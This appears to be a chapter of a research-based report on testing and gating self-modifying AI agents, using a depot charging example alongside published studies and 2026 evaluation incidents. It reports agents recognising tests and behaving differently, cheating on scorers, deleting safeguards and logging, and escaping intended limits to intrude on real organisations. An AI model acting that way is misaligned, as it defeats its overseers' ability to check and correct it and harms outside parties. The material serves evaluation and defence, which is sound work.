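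The limited release also mixes old and new agents, a combination that tests of either version alone don't cover. With three versions in use, there are 861 ways to divide 40 vans among them.

Rollback offers limited protection because it doesn't recall a payment or recharge a van that has already left. If the company restores the old code but keeps the notes that the new version wrote, the resulting agent is also untested. Other agents may also have adapted to the new version before the rollback.

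### How gate errors add up

Let *u* be the share of updates that are unsafe, *m* the share of those that the gate misses, and *N* the number of updates. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe release is:

1 − (1 − *um*)ᴺ

Suppose 5% of updates are unsafe and the gate misses 20% of those. Each update then has a 1% chance of being an unsafe release. With one update a week, the chance of at least one unsafe release in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. With one a day, it is 97%. To keep the yearly chance below 5% with weekly updates, the gate could miss only about 2% of unsafe updates.

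The harm also depends on how long a fault lasts. If each update completely replaced the one before, the depot would run an unsafe version for an average of about half a week per year. If later versions inherit the fault and nobody notices it, the average rises to nearly 12 weeks in the first year.

An error budget fixes the total risk in advance and divides it among the updates. A website team that promises 99.9% availability, for example, has a budget of 0.1% for outages and may stop releasing new features once that is used up. For a release gate, the budget could be a 5% chance per year of passing any version whose failure rate in the twin is above *x*. The probability that a version with failure rate *x* completes *n* independent runs without a failure is about e^(−*nx*). A single update that uses the whole budget therefore needs about 3/*x* clean runs. If 52 updates share the budget equally,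 each is allowed only about a 0.1% chance, which takes about 7/*x* runs.

If the updates never end, the company can give update number *k* a share of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of the budget, since these shares never add up to more than 1. The 52nd update then needs about 11/*x* runs, which is practical in a fast twin. The budget holds even if every proposed update is bad, but it covers only bad luck in the sampling, not errors in the twin.

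Reusing the same tests can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the company keeps a set of 200 simulated nights, and a new version fails on four of them. A developer, or the agent itself, fixes those four cases. The next version passes all 200, but if the fixes work only on those nights, it will still fail on about 2% of new ones.

Revealing less slows this down. If the gate reports only "pass" or "fail", then *k* uses of the same test set can lead to fewer than 2ᵏ different versions reaching it, whatever strategy the agent follows. Allowing for all of them, the set needs

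*n* = (3 + 0.69*k*) / *x*

independent cases to keep the total chance of a false pass below 5%. For 52 uses that is 39/*x*, or 13 times as many as for a single use. If the gate also reveals which nights failed, the number of possible versions grows much faster. In a twin, testers can get fresh nights cheaply by changing the random seed. Recordings of real incidents are scarce, so it makes sense to save them for the final check and report only the overall result.

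### Agents that rewrite their code, memory or tools

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system began with one coding agent, which had a fixed language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from its archive. That agent studied the logs of its own test results, proposed an improvement and edited its own code to produce a new agent, which the system tested on 10 programming tasks. Agents that did well moved on to larger sets of tasks, up to 200 for the best. Any agent that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

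The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The gains also held with another model. When the researchers put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the SWE-bench agents, the first agent scored 19.0% and the best scored 59.5%.

The tests measured only programming skill. Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept the agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no harmful behaviour, but they warn that repeated self-modification could amplify whatever a benchmark does not measure. So, Liu and Long (2026) report in *Masked Erosion* that in one case the system removed logging that its own detector of invented results relied on.

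The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change the procedure that chose and tested its agents, but some other systems have fewer fixed parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. A gate between versions is of little use for Live-SWE-Agent, because the agent is already using the new version before anyone could test it.

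*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how self-improvement affects safety. In one experiment, a coding agent repaired ordinary software for three rounds and summarized what it had learned. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without the summary. In another experiment, a program searched for the best way to organize an agent's work on coding exercises.

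| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, produced three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which could be the most dangerous one if the request was harmful.

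Agents often acted unsafely when they reused tools they had written for themselves. In 25 test cases, an agent first got a harmless task that it could write a tool for, such as unpacking an archive of files. It then got a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive designed to write outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Retraining had a similar effect on SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe actions SEAgent completed rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after it trained itself.

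*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents became less safe even when their memories contained only experience from harmless tasks. In tests every 20 steps, the success rate of attacks rose early on, and no model returned to its original level of safety.

The decline can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every 10. It behaved well until round 50, when it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. By round 60 its safety had fallen sharply. A monthly retest could miss such a change for weeks, which is a reason to retest when the agent's memory changes.

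Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The loops also rewarded only task success. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that showing that an agent reuses its memory or skills isn't evidence of a safe change unless the evaluation also measures safety. It is still unknown whether a loop can stay safe through many rounds without human input.

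### How safeguards disappear behind a gate

Adding a safety test to the gate doesn't fully solve the problem, because safeguards often overlap. In a study by So and colleagues, an agent acted for several people and kept notes containing their passwords. Four written safeguards discouraged it from using the wrong person's password. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of two was enough on its own. One labelled each note with its owner's name, and the other told the agent to compare a password with the user's own before using it. If an update deletes one of these two, the agent still behaves safely and passes a behavioural test, but a second deletion may leave it unprotected.

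In each of eight rounds, a program proposed deleting one of the remaining safeguards, and a gate compared the agent with and without that safeguard on 40 tasks. A gate that accepted any rise in the number of tasks solved let through 48% of the deletions, mostly because of random variation, and five of six agents ended up unprotected. A gate that required a statistically significant improvement let through 4%, and none of six agents lost its protection. With only six agents, however, that result is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 39%. Projecting the measured acceptance rates forward gives a 19% chance of losing protection by round 64.

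More testing can even make this worse. In a second environment, one safeguard told the agent to ask an owner before deleting data. The owner sometimes didn't reply, which lowered the agent's success rate by about 15 percentage points. With 20 tasks per comparison, the significance test kept the safeguard in all six agents, but with 40 tasks, all six lost it. The larger test was better at detecting real improvements, and removing the safeguard counted as an improvement under the gate's measure because it raised the success rate.

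So and colleagues also tried a gate that ran 120 extra tests for harm on each version. No agent became unprotected, but a single deletion would have left five of the six unprotected. That protection was not enough when the researchers gave the surviving instructions to a weaker model, which misused passwords in 21% of runs. The figure fell to 4% with a gate that also switched off each remaining safeguard in turn and checked that the others still prevented harm. A twin is a good place for such tests because nobody has to disable a safeguard in the real system. However, in the environment where safeguards slowed the agent down, keeping enough of them lowered its success rate by 35 percentage points.

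Most of these experiments forced the deletions, so they show how gates respond to such proposals, not how often a real agent would make them. When the researchers ran an existing optimizer called GEPA three times, it left the rules on passwords intact each time, but twice it rewrote another part of the instructions to tell the agent to log in with the passwords in its notes. The agent still behaved safely with the original model, but with the weaker one it misused passwords in 2 and 5 of 40 runs.

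A gate also needs a rule for when every option fails. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* reports 14 cases in which the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Keeping the current program left an unsafe program running in all 14 cases, even though the test had found the fault. Restoring the original program was safe every time.

The original version may no longer be safe if conditions have changed. In a further experiment, the system kept selecting an unsafe program in 22 of 48 editing histories because that program had scored well before the permission rules changed, even though each archive contained a correct one. When the archived programs were retested before selection, the chosen program passed the main tests in all 48 histories, but new combinations of events still exposed six unsafe programs. The sensible rule is to roll back to a version that passes current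 tests, and to pause if none does. In the main study, agents under that rule ended with correct programs and still cut running costs by more than 43%, not counting the cost of testing.

### Versions, limits and learning procedures

Retesting every version is the most direct approach, but it can't keep up with an agent that changes every hour. A developer can instead try to show that the agent's behavior stays within certain limits, or that its learning procedure is safe.

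| What the developer assures | Main evidence | When the evidence expires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version | Tests of that version in the twin | With every change to the agent | Testing may take longer than the version lasts |
| Fixed limits on behaviour | Tests or a proof of the monitor that enforces them | When the limits, the monitor or the equipment changes | Covers only harms that the monitor can recognize and stop in time |
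| The learning procedure | Many complete learning histories, or a proof covering every possible result | When the procedure or its conditions change | Each history counts as one test |

Fixed limits are often called a safety envelope. At the depot, a small controller could count the chargers in use and require each one to get permission before starting. At 11 kilowatts each, 27 chargers draw 297 kilowatts, so the controller refuses the 28th. The chargers then can't overload the cable, whatever the agents learn, provided that no charger can start without permission and no agent can alter the controller. A monitor that only measures the load needs a margin. If ten chargers can start before it reacts, it must act at 190 kilowatts, which leaves more than a third of the cable's capacity unused.

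The controller protects the cable, but it doesn't get the vans charged. Some limits are also hard to write down. A monitor can block a purchase above $10,000, but detecting that an agent has split one purchase into several requires a record of earlier purchases and a judgement about which belong together.

van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, in *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, recommend that agents only propose actions, and that a digital twin check each proposal against fixed limits before anything happens. They also want learned changes released only through a controlled process. This is an opinion piece from an industry group, published in February 2026, and it reports no tests. Separating proposals from actions is sound, but using one twin for both purposes creates a common weakness. If the twin has the wrong capacity for the cable, it will approve an unsafe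 agent before release and then approve that agent's unsafe actions.

Assuring the learning procedure means showing that every version it could produce is safe. This is feasible if the agents can learn very little. For example, if two agents each learn only the minute of the hour at which to start charging, there are 3,600 possible pairs of start times, and a tester can run them all. A tester can't list every version of an agent that writes its own code. The tester can still run many complete learning histories in the twin, but each history is only one trial for a failure that takes a whole history to develop. After 72 histories without an unsafe version, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of unsafe histories is still about 4%.

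If a program could inspect any proposed rewrite and decide whether it is safe, most of this testing would be unnecessary. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out such a program. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes rather than how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The proof uses the halting problem, as Franco and Gershenson's argument did.

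The words "every program" matter because a developer doesn't have to accept every program. A gate can reject any update it fails to verify, although it will then reject some safe ones. It can require the agent to supply a proof with each update, since checking a proof is mechanical even when finding one is hard. It can also restrict updates to a simple form. The two chargers that pass a permit back and forth have 16 possible states, because the permit is at A, at B or on its way in either direction, and each charger is on or off. A program can check every path through those states and confirm that the chargers are never both on. But the number of states grows quickly. Adding 20 yes-or-no items to the agents' memory multiplies it by about a million, and a language model's memory is far larger than that. Proofs are therefore practical for the controller that limits the agents, but seldom for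 the agents themselves.

### Rules that allow planned changes

Regulators face the same problem when an approved product keeps changing. In the United States, a December 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a medical device together with a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's December 2024 final guidance, the plan for an AI device should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. For example, a plan might let the maker of an X-ray program retrain it for new scanners as long as it still finds at least 95% of fractures in a test set. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

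The guidance covers changes that people make and changes that software makes automatically, and it allows devices to adapt differently at different hospitals. The changes must be specific enough for the manufacturer to test, however, and the device must keep its intended use. A plan can therefore cover a program that adjusts a threshold, but it would be hard to write one for an agent that may add any tool it finds useful.

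Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. A high-risk AI system that has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the law's requirements, needs a new one after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must do this for changes in performance as well as in the system itself, so "the agent will improve with experience" is unlikely to be enough. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

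Aviation is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, and excludes learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its 2024 roadmap, distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes in use, from "learning" AI, which does, and plans to deal with learned AI first. Developers can collect data in flight and use it to train a new version on the ground, but that version must be approved as a design change.

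## Agents that recognise the test, exploit it or act outside it

Approving an agent on simulated evidence means assuming that it behaved in the simulation as it would in service. The agent can make that assumption false by recognising the simulation and behaving differently there, getting a good score without doing the task, or acting on real systems that the testers thought it couldn't reach.

### When behaviour depends on recognising a test

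Suppose a purchasing agent breaks a spending rule in 0.1% of the runs it takes for tests and in 2% of those it takes for real work. It recognises 90% of its runs in the twin as tests, and it mistakes 1% of its real work for a test. Its rates of violation are:

In the twin: 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 2% = 0.29%

In the real system: 0.01 × 0.1% + 0.99 × 2% = 1.98%

The real rate is nearly seven times the simulated rate of 0.29%, even if the twin copies every price, supplier and delay correctly. More runs would only measure the simulated rate more precisely.

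Comparing two versions doesn't remove this error. Suppose the previous version broke the rule as often as the new one in each situation but recognised only half of the simulated runs. Its simulated rate would be 1.05%, so the update would seem to cut violations by 72%, although the agent is no safer in real work.

The size of the bias is the product of two differences. In this example, the agent suspects a test more often in the twin than in real work (by 89 percentage points), and it fails more often when it suspects nothing than when it suspects a test (by 1.9 points). If either difference is zero, there is no bias. Most published measurements cover only how often the agent suspects a test.

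Measured test awareness is high in tests that tempt a model to misbehave. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in about a tenth of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks. OpenAI also reports results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested Astra for deception and sabotage in six artificial environments. In those tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 41.1% of cases at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had three days for its tests, and it considers low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions weak evidence about the model either way.

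The true rates of recognition may be higher, because these figures include only what the model writes down. According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and can do more without writing any reasoning down. Test environments also contain many clues that they are tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 that an agent in one of its isolated environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite initial countermeasures.

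One objection is that an agent can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. OpenAI therefore separates "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, from "oversight gaming", in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. There is some evidence for the objection. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI left out the cases in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, Astra had about 57% fewer, so the awareness that the models wrote down doesn't explain its lead.

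This comparison can't rule out an effect from test awareness that the model didn't write down, and OpenAI acknowledges that reading a model's reasoning doesn't establish what caused its behaviour. Testers could check more directly by starting two what-if runs from the same snapshot, adding an obvious sign of a test to one, and comparing the failure rates. The other run would still have to be realistic enough for the agent to take it for real work.

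### When the agent satisfies only the scorer

An agent trained in a twin may come to rely on errors in the twin's model of the real system. The scorer can have errors too, and an agent may find them during the test. Suppose the release gate for the depot's charging agents calculates peak load from readings taken once a minute. An agent that switches its chargers off just before each reading and on just afterwards will pass, even though the cable is overloaded for most of every minute.

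METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, couldn't reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon because the model cheated. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

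| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. Counting the attempts as failures is right if Sol couldn't have done those tasks honestly, but nobody knows whether it could. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

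The attempt matters for a safety claim regardless of what it shows about the model's ability. A tester should record it as a rule violation, separately from the task score.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it examined tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. AISI used a language model to search the test records for attempts. It can miss some, so the reported rates are lower limits. The rates showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Asking the models afterwards didn't reliably reveal the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore also has people read the records behind its published capability results.

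Testers can measure this tendency by planting a shortcut. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark and hid a second copy of the answer in the equipment around the test, where the agent had no permission to go. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made a serious attempt to reach it in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI developed the test after the kind of incident described below, and cautions that results from two planted shortcuts are weak evidence of how agents behave in other situations.

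A fall in detected cheating is also ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so overt, because that suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR says it might worry more, since they may have learned to avoid detection. It is safer to keep the scorer and its data where the agent can't reach them. In the depot's twin, the scorer should use the simulated load at every moment, which the agents can't alter, rather than the meter readings, which they can anticipate.

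### Tests that reached real organisations

If an agent games the scorer, the twin's results are wrong, but they do no harm outside the twin until someone acts on them. In 2026, several developers and evaluators disclosed that agents had affected outsiders during the tests themselves.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic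 and the company that built the tests had left the connection open, so the models didn't need to break out. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by the time of the report had not noticed the intrusions.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the targets were real, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility but rejected it, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. Acting on this belief, it released software that ran on 15 real systems. An experimental model, the most recent of the three, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from these cases, which were not a controlled comparison.

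Anthropic later searched much more widely, using its models to review 9.2 million records that a first scan had picked out. It now counts four incidents, all in tests from the same partner, and reports no others of similar or greater severity. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) describes a similar case, in which OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the test.

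According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its testers deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. The testers had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs in July 2026, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of these 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

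The agents had no instructions to deceive anyone, but they also had none on how they could use the internet, as OpenAI points out in its own account. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI doesn't think this error fully explains the behaviour, because agents also acted this way in runs where they had what they needed.

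The open connection also allowed some runs to influence others. One agent left public messages and accounts for other agents working on the same task, and later agents found and used them. A tester therefore can't treat these runs as independent trials when calculating a failure rate.

If an agent can reach real systems, the test is already a deployment. If an agent in the depot's twin can place orders with the electricity company's live trading service, a what-if run may buy real electricity. Such a test may be riskier than a normal release, because testers often remove safeguards to see what a model can do, and they don't yet have the results that would justify letting it act. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm three days after the unauthorised actions began. The institute then stopped all the runs within an hour, which suggests that monitoring the test as it ran could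 have prevented most of those actions.

### Finding the same behaviour in a sealed simulation

AISI ran its next test for this behaviour without an internet connection. Before Astra's release, AISI gave it difficult cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to be available and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models generated the response to every action, so the agent had no real system to attack.

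Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Testers had again switched off the filters meant to block such attacks. OpenAI's safety report on Astra gives a different figure for AISI's test, 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet. The two figures must come from different runs or ways of counting, so neither is a general rate for the model.

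AISI also used the simulation to test a remedy. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, the count fell from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but they don't guarantee compliance. Astra often asked for permission first, and sometimes went ahead after only an automatic reply.

AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that its surroundings are simulated, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave towards real targets. The simulated failure rate would then overstate the real one, the opposite of the error in the purchasing agent's case.

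Even then, the finding would be a concern, because agents can also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did. Suppose an agent attacks in 30% of the tasks it believes are simulated and never otherwise. If it mistakes 1% of its real tasks for simulations, it will attack in 0.3% of its real tasks.

### Realism and isolation

Live connections give an agent current data, working tools and people who react, with fewer signs that it is being tested. Isolation protects everyone outside the test but removes some of the conditions the test is meant to reproduce. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time and is building finer controls on what agents can reach. OpenAI has also moved towards isolated test environments and restricted network and tool access for its more capable models. It paused work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

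Testers can still learn a lot without live connections, as test results AISI published in December 2026 show. AISI built a well-defended network for a fictional company, with no deliberate weakness, and asked models to take control of its research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that it kept the internet off throughout. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while Sol always failed.

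Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the simulated network had no security staff to respond to an attack, no ordinary users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. The testers also turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well inside the simulated computers. The results are therefore strong evidence of what the models can do against such a network, but weaker evidence of what would happen to a real company with security staff watching.

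This test also had a configuration error, which gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The error made the result harder to interpret but harmed nobody, whereas a network configuration error in Anthropic's tests exposed three organisations.

Testers can recover part of the lost realism without giving agents full access:

| Arrangement | What it preserves | What can still go wrong |
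|---|---|---|
| Tools stored inside the test | Agents can install what they need | The copies go out of date, or a tool is missing |
| Read-only access to a live service | Current data | A question can reveal private information, and some "lookups" change something |
| Recorded responses | Exactly what the real service returned | The recording has no answer to a new request |
| Responses from a language model | An answer to any request | Contradictions mislead the agent or reveal the simulation |

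Stored tools would have met one of AISI's reasons for allowing internet access. Read-only access needs a separate program that blocks everything except approved requests, because an agent may ignore an instruction not to change anything. Even then, the tester has to check what each request does. At the depot, asking the electricity company for tomorrow's prices is harmless, but asking for a quote might reserve capacity that another customer needs.

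Recorded responses are safest for requests that an update is unlikely to change, such as asking for a weather forecast. As with any replay, there is no recorded response when the agent does something new. The tester can then let a language model answer, as OpenAI did with its coding agents, and mark those runs so that an invented response isn't mistaken for a recorded one.

Some questions, such as how real suppliers respond to an agent's offers, will still need a live test. The company should treat it as a pilot from the start, limit what the agent can spend and whom it can contact, keep the safeguards on, and have someone able to stop the test at once.
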